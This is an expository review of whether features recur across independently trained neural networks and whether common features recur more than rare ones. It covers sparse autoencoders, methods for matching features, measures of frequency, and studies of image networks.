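# How often features recur across independently trained networks, and whether common features recur more than rare ones

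## How features are matched across networks, and what counts as frequent

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large number of numerical weights. It learns to represent properties of its input, called features, such as an edge at a particular angle in a photograph or the fact that a passage of text is in Korean. Two networks with the same design and training data can still start from different random weights if they are given different seeds. A seed is a number that determines the starting weights and sometimes also the order of the training data. The trained networks tend to perform about equally well, but this doesn't mean they contain the same features.

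Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers from different random seeds, and all four had an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. Some neurons in one network had near-perfect counterparts in another, while others had no counterpart. Later studies of language models found a similar mixture, and in several of them common features seemed to recur more often than rare ones.

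A feature recurs when a sufficiently similar one appears in another training run. A frequency gradient is a systematic change in recurrence with frequency, and it is positive when common features recur more than rare ones. Some studies find no gradient or a negative one. Part of the disagreement comes from the studies using these terms differently. They retrained different things, used different rules for what counts as similar, and measured different quantities as "frequency".

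### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. In a language model most neurons sit in feed-forward layers, whose output Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Row $j$ of $W_{in}$ determines which inputs make neuron $j$ fire. For each input, the layer's neurons produce a list of numbers, which is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

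It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one feature. Often it does not. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They therefore treat a feature as a direction in the activation space, which may run along one neuron's axis but usually cuts across many:

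$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The unit vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active on the input.

The leading explanation for why a network spreads features across neurons like this is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed superposition by training a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five,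 arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because activity in one looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but sparse features seldom fire together, so the interference does little harm. A feature's rarity therefore affects how a network stores it, separately from its importance to the task.

### Sparse autoencoders

To recover features from superposition, researchers train a second, simpler network on the first one's activations. This is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a long learned list, and each entry in the list is a dictionary feature. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version:

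$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The encoder $W_{enc}$ determines which dictionary features fire. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so $z$ holds only non-negative strengths. Each column of the decoder $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one dictionary feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

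The left-hand term is reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which adds up all the strengths and so raises the loss when many features are active at once. As a side effect, it shrinks every active strength toward zero, including those that should be large.

TopK dictionaries keep the $k$ largest entries of $z$ on each input and set the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features in advance, so training needs no sparsity penalty and only minimizes reconstruction error. With an L1 penalty, the number of active features varies from input to input, and the experimenter has to tune $\lambda$ to get roughly the sparsity they want.

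The choice between L1 and TopK dictionaries affects how often features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on one layer of the language model GPT-2. In an L1 dictionary with about 62 active features per token (a word or a piece of one), 81% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs. In a TopK dictionary with 64 active features per token, 52% did. But the L1 dictionary's reconstruction was less accurate, capturing 83% of the variance compared with 89% for the TopK dictionary. A high recurrence rate can therefore depend as much on the dictionary's design as on the network.

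Dictionaries can also contain dead features, which stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of a dictionary's features die when they took no countermeasures. A dead feature still has a decoder vector, so it is included in any comparison of directions. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries with $k = 256$, and 69% of the features never fired. Only 3.4% of all features recurred in every seed they tried, compared with about 16% of live features.

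### Matching rules and thresholds

Dictionary features come in no particular order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling the entries of a finished dictionary gives another that computes exactly the same function. Neurons within a layer can be reordered in the same way. Any comparison therefore has to begin with matching, which needs a measure of similarity and a rule for forming pairs.

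The most direct measure is the cosine similarity of two decoder vectors:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It is only meaningful if both dictionaries describe the same space, and two separately trained networks generally do not share one. Many SAEs read the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. As Elhage and colleagues explain, the axes of this space are not special. One could rotate all the vectors and undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and the model would behave identically with completely different coordinates. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that among nine separately trained copies of the small language model Pythia-70m, a dictionary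 from one copy fails badly when applied directly to another, and attributes this to an unknown rotation between them.

For two different networks the usual solution is to compare when features fire. Researchers run both networks on the same text, record the activations $u_i$ and $v_j$ of two features (or two neurons) on every token, and compute the Pearson correlation:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(u_i - \bar{u}_i)(v_j - \bar{v}_j)]}{\sigma_{u_i}\,\sigma_{v_j}}$$

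This method doesn't require the networks to share coordinates, but it needs enough text for both features to fire a reasonable number of times. Rare features fire less often, so sampling error affects them more. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens.

On a single network, matching features by direction and matching them by activation mostly agree. Lim and colleagues used cosine similarity to identify recurring features, then compared the activations of the matched pairs on held-out text. The median correlation was 0.90 at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates.

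As for the pairing rule, nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature in run A its most similar feature in run B, whether or not another feature has already taken it. One-to-one matching uses each feature once and picks the assignment $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i s_{i,\pi(i)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between feature $i$ in A and feature $j$ in B. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment without trying every possibility. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, build their consistency score this way, averaging the absolute cosine similarity over the matched pairs. Because of the absolute value, two vectors that point in exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match.

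The two rules can disagree. Take three features in each run, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2. With a threshold of 0.7, all three features recur. One-to-one matching can use B1 only once. The best of the six possible assignments pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for a total of 0.95 + 0.15 + 0.80 = 1.90. Swapping the partners of A1 and A2 lowers the total to 1.75. In the best assignment, A2's match is below the threshold, so recurrence falls from 100% to 67%. Nearest-neighbour results also depend on which network the matching starts from. Matching from B to A finds good partners for B1 and B2, but the best match for B3 is only 0.25.

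Li and colleagues suggest that this might arise in practice if one network devotes six neurons to human faces and another devotes five. A one-to-one rule then leaves the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated partner, even though both networks represent faces well. If runs tend to differ in how finely they divide common concepts, a one-to-one rule will understate how often common features recur, and so understate any tendency for them to recur more than rare ones. A nearest-neighbour rule will tend to hide the difference in how finely the runs divide concepts. For dictionaries, the choice of rule seems to have little practical effect. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features matched by at least one rule were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the share of recurring features barely changed between the rules.

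Most of the dictionary studies count a match when cosine similarity reaches 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees. This is a strict threshold in high dimensions. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, and the best match among 8,192 random candidates would reach only about 0.17. Lim and colleagues tested the threshold on a real dictionary by randomly rotating the dictionary it was compared with, which preserves that dictionary's internal geometry but destroys any correspondence between the two. After the rotation, no pair of features reached 0.7.

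The same number can still sit inside rules of different strictness. Paulo and Belrose require a cosine of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder vectors, and the same partner in both matchings. Gerasimov and colleagues look only at the decoder, but repeat the comparison across many runs and record the share of runs in which a feature finds a match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{runs with a match for feature } i}{\text{runs compared}}$$

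Lim and colleagues call a feature stable if it has a match in every other seed and unstable if it has a match in none. When they look for predictors of stability, they exclude features that match in only some of the other seeds. Recurrence percentages from these studies are not interchangeable.

### Three quantities that go by the name of frequency

Activation frequency is the share of tokens or images on which a feature fires. For a dictionary feature with strength $z_{n,i}$ on token $n$, over $N$ tokens, it is

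$$\omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{z_{n,i} > 0\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it does not. This is easy to compute, and most of the dictionary studies use it. But it describes a feature, a dictionary and a body of text together. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for the abbreviated name of the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, which fired on 0.02% of tokens. That is surprisingly often for one journal, and it reflects the heavy presence of scientific papers in the Pile, the text collection they used. On a collection of novels the same feature would hardly fire at all.

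Concept frequency is how often something occurs in the training data, such as how many times a word appears in the text or how many of the photographs contain a dog. It can differ from activation frequency by orders of magnitude, because a dictionary may split one concept among many entries. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features in one of their larger dictionaries that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of context. The word is about as common as any in English, but each of those features covers only some of its uses. A larger dictionary can also make features rarer while the data stay the same. For example, text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, had one feature in a dictionary of 512 entries and three in a dictionary of 4,096.

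Explained variance measures how much of the variation in a network's activations a reconstruction captures:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A single feature's contribution depends on how strongly it fires as well as how often. Suppose a feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and it fires on a share $p$ of tokens, always with strength $a$. It then accounts for variance of $a^2 p(1-p)$. A common feature that fires on 10% of tokens with strength 1 accounts for 0.09. A rare feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens with strength 20 accounts for about 0.40. The rare feature fires a hundred times less often and explains more than four times as much variance.

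Transformers tend to produce an unusually long activation vector at the first position in a sequence. Lim and colleagues report that this vector is 9 times the median length in Pythia-70m and 34 times the median in GPT-2 small. In a sequence of 128 tokens, the first position makes up 0.8% of the data. If every other token's vector had the median length, the first would account for 39% of the total squared length in Pythia-70m and 90% in GPT-2 small. Lim and colleagues kept this position in their data and did not test whether removing it changes their results.

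They did, however, measure frequency and contribution separately, testing how well each alone distinguishes stable features from unstable ones on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Activation frequency scored 0.610. Reconstruction contribution, the rise in squared error from deleting the feature, scored 0.802. This measure averages only over tokens where the feature fires, so it captures the feature's effect per use rather than the total variance it explains. Even so, findings about high-variance features cannot be assumed to hold for frequent ones.

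Li and colleagues call unmatched neurons "rare", meaning that few networks learn them. This label describes recurrence, so it is not evidence that recurrence depends on frequency. Studies also tend to set a minimum number of firings. When fitting their predictors, Lim and colleagues exclude features that fire fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or less than about once in 13,000 tokens. The cutoff is sensible, but it excludes the range where recurrence might change most steeply with frequency.

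### What changes between runs

Experiments on recurrence come in three kinds, and they support different conclusions.

In a dictionary rerun, researchers train several dictionaries on the activations of a single trained network, using a different seed for each. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all do this. Because the network and its features stay the same, the experiment measures how reliably the dictionary method finds those features, not whether they recur across independently trained networks. Some of these studies also feed the data to every run in the same order, which Lim and colleagues acknowledge probably makes their dictionaries easier to match.

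In a network rerun, researchers train the same design again from a new seed. Li and colleagues did this with image classifiers. Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, assuming that a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a network. Neurons have the advantage that researchers can compare them directly, without a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues compared both neurons and dictionary features in a pair of one-layer transformers. The median correlation with the closest counterpart in the other network was 0.72 for dictionary features and 0.46 for neurons, so the choice of unit can affect how similar two networks appear.

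The remaining kind of experiment changes the architecture or the dataset. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Both were trained on the Pile with the same tokenization, so they differed in architecture but not in data. If features recurred across the two models, that would be the strongest evidence that features come from the data rather than from one architecture. A failure to recur is harder to interpret, because changing the architecture also means using a new network seed and a new dictionary.

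### The noise ceiling

If two dictionaries trained on the same network agree only partly, dictionaries from two different networks will probably agree no better, even if the networks have identical features. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement to expect given the method's randomness. Researchers estimate it by repeating the analysis on one unchanged network.

Wang and colleagues found each Pythia dictionary feature's highest correlation with any feature in a comparison dictionary, then averaged these values. The average was 0.74 when the comparison dictionary came from Mamba, 0.76 when it came from a Pythia model trained from a different seed, and 0.81 when it was a new dictionary trained on the same Pythia model. Most of Mamba's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 therefore appears even when the network is unchanged. Retraining the network lowers the average by roughly another 0.05,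 and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.02.

A study of frequency needs a ceiling for each frequency band rather than a single average, since the ceiling may itself depend on how often features fire. Suppose two dictionaries on one network agree at 0.5 for rare features and 0.9 for common ones, and a comparison between two networks gives the same numbers. Agreement between networks would rise steeply with frequency, but this would not be evidence that rare features differ more from network to network. To show that they do, a study would have to find that agreement between networks falls further below the ceiling for rare features than for common ones.

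The comparison also needs a baseline, because the best match among thousands of candidates will have some positive correlation by chance. Gurnee and colleagues estimate this chance correlation by replacing the other network's neurons with random mixtures of them and finding the best match again, then subtract it from the original correlation. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 model with random, untrained weights, the share of features that reliably recurred fell sharply. At least in that setting, the dictionary method does not produce recurrence on its own.

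If common features recur more than rare ones, the reason may be that any good learner would find a core set of features, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests. The difference may instead come from sampling and training noise, which could make rare features harder to recover and match even when every network has them.

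## Image networks: edge detectors, high-variance directions and object dimensions

Researchers had an early reason to suspect that separately trained networks share a core of features, because the first layer of a network trained on photographs usually learns to detect edges at particular angles and patches of colour, whatever the network's design. Edges and patches of colour are also among the most common things in photographs, but studies of image networks only partly support the idea that features recur because they are common. Agreement between networks is strongest in the first few layers and weakens in deeper ones. The largest comparison of individual features, which covered 162 networks, found almost no link between how widely a feature is shared and how much it contributes to a network's representation.

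### Neurons with and without counterparts

Li and colleagues based their four classifiers on AlexNet, a 2012 image network with five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter counts here as one neuron. The researchers ran the networks on the validation photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and recorded every neuron's activation at every position. They then correlated each neuron in one network with every neuron in the same layer of another, and paired neurons in two ways, by nearest-neighbour matching and by one-to-one matching.

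In the first layer, the correlations between nearest neighbours ranged from about 0.3 to almost 1, and 17% of the neurons had no match above 0.5. That share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The use of correlation as the measure doesn't seem to explain the pattern. When Li and colleagues switched to mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

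Li and colleagues sorted the neurons of two networks into groups by correlation and found that the shared neurons included familiar detectors. In the first layer, one group held detectors for 135-degree edges from both networks, two others held detectors for 45-degree edges, and several held detectors for patches of colour. In the second layer, both networks had learned a feature for green objects, but one divided it among four neurons and the other among three.

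A neuron with no single counterpart in another network may still correspond to a combination of neurons there. To check, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from the neurons in the other, with an L1 penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. With a modest loss of accuracy, the map used an average of only 4.7 neurons per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Many early features that lack a single counterpart therefore seem to be spread over a handful of neurons. From the third layer on, the map predicted poorly even without a penalty. In the fourth layer, its error was 0.478 with no penalty and 0.488 with the heaviest one. Li and colleagues could not explain why, so it remains unclear whether the deeper features were missing from the other network or the map failed to find them.

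The same paper comes closest to the question of frequency in an appendix on how strongly neurons fire on average. Within a layer, the most active neurons had averages ten to a hundred times higher than the least active. In the first layer, the most active filters generally responded to broad, smooth patterns and the least active to fine detail. Li and colleagues attribute this to natural images, in which broad patterns are more common and carry more energy.

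The most active neurons differed between networks, although they should have been similar if common patterns reliably produced the same features. The two most active first-layer filters in one network responded to plain black or light blue regions, while none of the top eight in two of the other networks did. The most active edge detector was horizontal in two networks and vertical in the other two. In the second layer, a detector for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar neurons in two others averaged about 27. A feature can therefore recur even when its average activation differs more than fourfold between networks, which is a problem for any study that measures frequency or strength in only one of the networks it compares.

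Li and colleagues also noticed that the least active neurons in the second layer seemed to respond to rare, specific concepts. They didn't test whether these were the neurons that lacked counterparts in other networks, so they didn't measure how recurrence varies with a feature's frequency.

### Almost no small groups that match

Three years later, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one that compared Pythia with Mamba, reached a much more negative conclusion in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They trained two families of image classifier, VGG and ResNet, on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. For each experiment they trained five networks from different seeds and compared them in pairs.

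They represented each neuron $v$ by the vector $\mathbf{z}_v$ of its activations over the validation images. A group of neurons $X$ in one network matches a group $Y$ in the other if weighted sums of each group can approximate every neuron in the other group:

$$\mathrm{dist}(\mathbf{z}_x, \mathrm{span}(\mathbf{z}_Y)) \le \epsilon\lVert \mathbf{z}_x\rVert \ \text{ for all } x \in X, \qquad \mathrm{dist}(\mathbf{z}_y, \mathrm{span}(\mathbf{z}_X)) \le \epsilon\lVert \mathbf{z}_y\rVert \ \text{ for all } y \in Y$$

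Here $\mathrm{span}$ means the set of all weighted sums, and $\epsilon$ is the error allowed. The definition uses spans because the next layer receives only weighted sums of these neurons. Two groups with the same span can therefore pass on the same information, even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

Wang and colleagues use this definition to examine how fine-grained the similarity is. They call a match simple if it can't be split into smaller matches. Two networks with the same neurons would have many simple matches with one neuron on each side, while two that share only a few subspaces would have simple matches of modest size. They found neither pattern. In most convolutional layers very few neurons belonged to any match, and in deep networks the share was close to zero. It was higher near the input, and sometimes near the output, where two accurate classifiers have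 to produce similar answers. Even in those layers, small simple matches were scarce.

Much of the apparent disagreement with Li and colleagues probably comes from the stricter test. For a single pair of neurons, the condition amounts to a cosine similarity of at least $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the two activation vectors would need a cosine of at least about 0.87, and a pair with a cosine of 0.5 would pass only if $\epsilon$ were also at least about 0.87. The test is stricter still because the two groups must approximate each other. The search begins with all the neurons in both layers and removes any that the other network can't approximate. Each removal leaves fewer neurons with which to approximate the rest, so one removal can cause others. Li and colleagues' linear map could predict a neuron even from neurons that had no counterparts themselves.

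Wang and colleagues concluded that either the networks had learned different representations or subspace matching was a poor measure of similarity. Later work on "Rosetta neurons", units whose activations match across several vision models, suggests that at least some single-neuron matches are real.

### Directions with high variance

Comparing neurons may be the wrong approach if two networks store the same information along different axes. Several later studies compared directions instead, and their results suggest that only high-variance directions recur, which would be a version of the frequency gradient with variance in place of frequency.

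Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, looked for shared directions in the weights of image classifiers rather than in their activations. For each layer, they computed the covariance matrix of the neurons' weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the weights along one of them. The leading eigenvectors are those with the most variance.

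They began with the spatial part of the weights, which determines how a filter combines neighbouring pixels. From the second layer onward, the leading eigenvectors looked much the same across layers, filter widths (three, five and seven pixels) and training datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). They looked much the same even in a network trained on ImageNet with random labels. Two eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues sometimes swapped order.

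The rest of the weights determine how a layer mixes its input channels, which are the outputs of the previous layer's neurons. These are harder to compare because each network's channels form their own arbitrary coordinate system. Guth and Ménard therefore looked for the rotation $A$ that best maps one network's activations $\phi(x)$ onto the other's $\phi'(x)$:

$$\min_{A^{\top}A = I} \ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert A\,\phi(x) - \phi'(x)\rVert^2$$

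They applied the same rotation to the next layer's weights and then compared the eigenvectors. In two networks trained on ImageNet from different random starts, the leading eigenvectors were very similar. Networks trained on different datasets, including two disjoint sets of 100 ImageNet classes, also shared leading eigenvectors over a range of layers. The similarity decreased with depth, which Guth and Ménard attribute to the later layers becoming specific to the task.

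These networks started from separate random weights, so the shared channel directions are evidence of recurrence across independent training. But for this comparison, Guth and Ménard gave every network the same frozen spatial filters, built from the eigenvectors they had already found. The networks could differ only in how they mixed channels, which may have made them more alike than ordinary classifiers.

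Low-variance eigenvectors would also differ between networks for purely statistical reasons, because a layer has too few neurons to estimate them accurately. In the statistical model that Guth and Ménard use, they count an eigenvalue as learned only if it exceeds $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$ times the variance of the initial random weights, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of inputs to neurons. If a layer has as many inputs as neurons, the threshold is four times the initial variance.

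In the random-label experiments, two networks trained on the same photographs with different random labels developed similar channel weights, but these had little in common with the weights that networks learned from the true labels (a normalised similarity of only about 0.2). The photographs were the same in every case, so the shared directions must depend on the kind of task as well as on the images. Variance in the weights also does not indicate how often a feature fires, since a high-variance direction in this study could matter for nearly every photograph or for only a few.

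In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim about shared directions. They analysed the weights of more than 1,200 models and report that, within each architecture, a few directions capture most of the variance in the weights of all the models together, regardless of how they were initialised or what they were trained on.

Many of these models were not trained independently, however. About 500 are LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed base model. All 500 were trained on the same language model, Mistral-7B, so they began with the same features and the same coordinates. Their shared directions suggest that fine-tuning changes a model in a limited number of ways, but they are weak evidence about whether models trained from different random weights would develop the same features. Kaushik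 and colleagues describe another 50 models, all LLaMA3-8B, as having different initialisations. But LLaMA3-8B is a particular pretrained model, so these probably share a base as well. The paper also describes its collection of about 500 vision transformers as having different initialisations. Its results for several collections trained from scratch, including ResNet-50 image networks, bear more directly on recurrence.

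Kaushik and colleagues cite earlier theory consistent with universal subspaces. For example, in the limit of infinitely wide networks, a function set by the architecture and the distribution of starting weights governs training. But their own theorem only concerns how accurately one can estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks, and they state that it doesn't imply such a subspace exists. Two models that share a subspace can still use different individual directions within it, so a shared subspace is weaker evidence than a shared feature.

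In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) studied representations rather than weights. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, credit this paper and several others with showing that diverse vision models share some structure, and that this shared structure matches activity in the human visual cortex better than model-specific structure does. According to Mahner and colleagues, none of these papers established what the shared structure contains.

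### Measuring universality across 162 vision models

Mahner and colleagues' collection includes 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and a few other designs. Some of the networks were trained on category labels, some on captions, and some on images alone. Most come from separate training runs, but some are related. Three large networks, for instance, each appear twice, in their original form and in a version whose name marks it as fine-tuned on ImageNet. Li and colleagues retrained one design from several seeds, but Mahner and colleagues instead tested which features recur when almost everything about the network changes.

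They showed every model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the penultimate layer, just before the output. They didn't compare these activations directly, because each model has its own coordinates. Instead they calculated how similar each model's responses were to every pair of photographs, which gives a table of similarities $S$ with the same rows and columns for every model. They then approximated each table with 50 dimensions:

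$$S \approx W W^{\top}, \qquad W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is one dimension, and its entries indicate how strongly each photograph belongs to it. A dimension might have high values for photographs of food and values near zero for everything else. Because no entry can be negative, dimensions can only add to the similarity between two photographs, which tends to make them easier to interpret. The 162 models yield 8,100 dimensions in total.

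Mahner and colleagues checked whether a dimension recurs by comparing its column with the columns from another model, using squared cosine similarity and one-to-one matching. Squaring lowers the scores, so a cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold in the dictionary studies, becomes 0.49. They set no threshold and defined a dimension's universality as its average score across all the other models.

This average needs a correction because two dimensions with no negative values have some similarity even if they are unrelated. The effect is larger for dimensions that cover many photographs. If two dimensions are each active, at equal strength, on a random half of the photographs, their expected squared cosine is about 0.25. If each is active on a random 1%, it is about 0.0001. Uncorrected scores would therefore rise with frequency even among unrelated dimensions.

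Mahner and colleagues removed this effect by shuffling the photographs in the other model's columns. This keeps each column's values but destroys any correspondence between the two models. They repeated the matching on 1,000 shuffled versions and took the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a chance level $a$ for each dimension. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s - a}{1 - a}\right)$$

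A raw score of 0.40 with a chance level of 0.10 becomes 0.33, and any score below the chance level becomes zero.

The corrected universality scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, with an average of 0.196. Most models had both widely shared and idiosyncratic dimensions. About 80% had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter. When Mahner and colleagues recalculated the scores without each model's own architectural family, the results correlated at 0.83 with the originals, so related models in the collection probably don't account for the main pattern. Replacing one-to-one matching with nearest-neighbour matching changed the scores less, with a correlation of 0.978.

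No dimension could be expected to score 1, because the factorisation is partly random. Mahner and colleagues repeated it from different random starts on each unchanged model and found a median agreement of 0.84. The most universal dimension scored 0.54, which is 64% of this ceiling. They acknowledge that the ceiling would be lower if it included the variation from retraining a model with a new seed. Some of the gap between 0.54 and 0.84 may therefore come from training noise rather than differences between designs.

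The ceiling also ranged from 0.23 to 0.995 across dimensions. If repeated factorisations of the same model barely reproduce a dimension, it will look model-specific when compared with other models. The universality score corrects each dimension for chance agreement but not for its own ceiling, so some low scores may reflect the method rather than the network.

Mahner and colleagues also tested whether training was necessary for networks to share dimensions. When they scored dimensions from untrained networks against the trained models, the average was 0.047, barely above the 0.030 for random noise. But when they compared untrained networks with each other, the average was 0.223, similar to the agreement among trained models. Network design and the statistics of photographs can evidently produce shared dimensions without any learning, although these are mostly different from the dimensions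 that trained models share. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't prove that networks have learned the same thing.

### Widely shared dimensions are not the most important ones

Mahner and colleagues found that model-specific dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity table as universal ones. They measured each dimension's contribution by removing it and recording how much less of the table the remaining dimensions explained. The correlation between contribution and universality was 0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions, and the median correlation within individual models was 0.08. If high-variance features recurred more, the dimensions that contributed most should have been the most universal.

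A related control also counts against the variance explanation. Mahner and colleagues ran the same analysis on the 50 highest-variance directions of the raw pixels. These directions had an average universality of 0.031, about the same as random noise. They should have matched the trained models well if the models shared dimensions simply because they all picked up the strongest variation in the photographs.

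These results contrast with those of Lim and colleagues, who found that a feature's contribution to reconstruction predicted fairly well whether it recurred across dictionaries. But they retrained only the dictionaries. A feature with a large contribution may be easy for every dictionary to find in one network but absent from a network with a different design.

The near-zero correlation suggests that, among dimensions that are all fairly important, the more important ones don't recur more often. Weak features might still recur much less than any of these, as weak eigenvectors did in Guth and Ménard's comparison. This analysis would largely miss such features, because the 50 dimensions per model cover only the main structure of each representation, and features that vary little across the photographs have little effect on the similarity table.

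It also doesn't directly test the effect of frequency. Every kind of object has exactly 12 photographs, however common or obscure it is in the world or in the models' training data, so the test set lacks the differences in frequency needed to test whether common features recur more than rare ones. Mahner and colleagues did not measure how often each object appeared in training.

### Shared concepts and idiosyncratic textures

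The content of the universal dimensions fits a simple gradient less easily. Mahner and colleagues selected 1,059 representative dimensions and showed raters the 64 photographs with the highest values on each. The raters judged whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither.

The majority label was "neither", meaning no shared concept or appearance, for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% had a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance. A dimension for prepared food had a universality of 0.30, and one for plants and greenery had 0.29. A dimension for round, dial-like objects, which raters labelled as visual, had 0.15, and one with no evident theme had 0.01.

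When people could interpret a model-specific dimension, it usually captured something low-level and visual, such as colour or texture, because conceptual dimensions were rare among model-specific ones. Visual dimensions made up roughly the same share of dimensions across the whole range of universality.

The raters' judgements were fairly noisy. When Mahner and colleagues split the raters for a dimension into two random halves, the halves typically chose the same label only 57% of the time. But two checks without human ratings gave the same result. One measured how much of a dimension's variation lies between kinds of object rather than between photographs of the same kind. This share was about 78% for the most universal tenth of dimensions and 29% for the least universal tenth, and across all dimensions it correlated with universality at 0.63. The other tested how well each dimension could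 be predicted from either the meanings of the object names or simple image statistics such as brightness, colour and contrast. Dimensions that were easier to predict from word meanings were more universal, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 for two different measures of meaning. How well image statistics predicted a dimension was unrelated to its universality.

This is some evidence against the idea that common features recur because they are common. Almost every photograph has colour and texture, while only some show food or plants, so if frequency decided what recurs, we would expect colours and textures to be the most universal dimensions. This argument is rough because Mahner and colleagues do not report how many photographs each dimension covers, and a dimension for one particular texture could be quite rare.

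The choice of models is another possible explanation. At least 64 of the 162 learned to sort photographs into the same 1,000 ImageNet categories, and a layer just before the output of such a network should separate kinds of object. Mahner and colleagues found some evidence that the training task matters by comparing 25 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks. Those trained to classify objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and a network trained to remove noise from images had the least. All the groups in this comparison were well below the full collection's median for universality.

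But category labels can't be the whole explanation. Among nine transformers trained on the same collection of images, those that learned from images alone scored no lower on universality than those that learned from captions. Universality also didn't depend reliably on a model's architecture, size or accuracy.

Training data made some difference when it left out most objects. A network trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, compared with 0.106 for the same design trained on ImageNet, even though the face dataset was more than twice as large. This is the closest the study comes to varying how often concepts appear in training, and the difference is in the expected direction. But the comparison includes only four networks, whose datasets differ in size as well as content.

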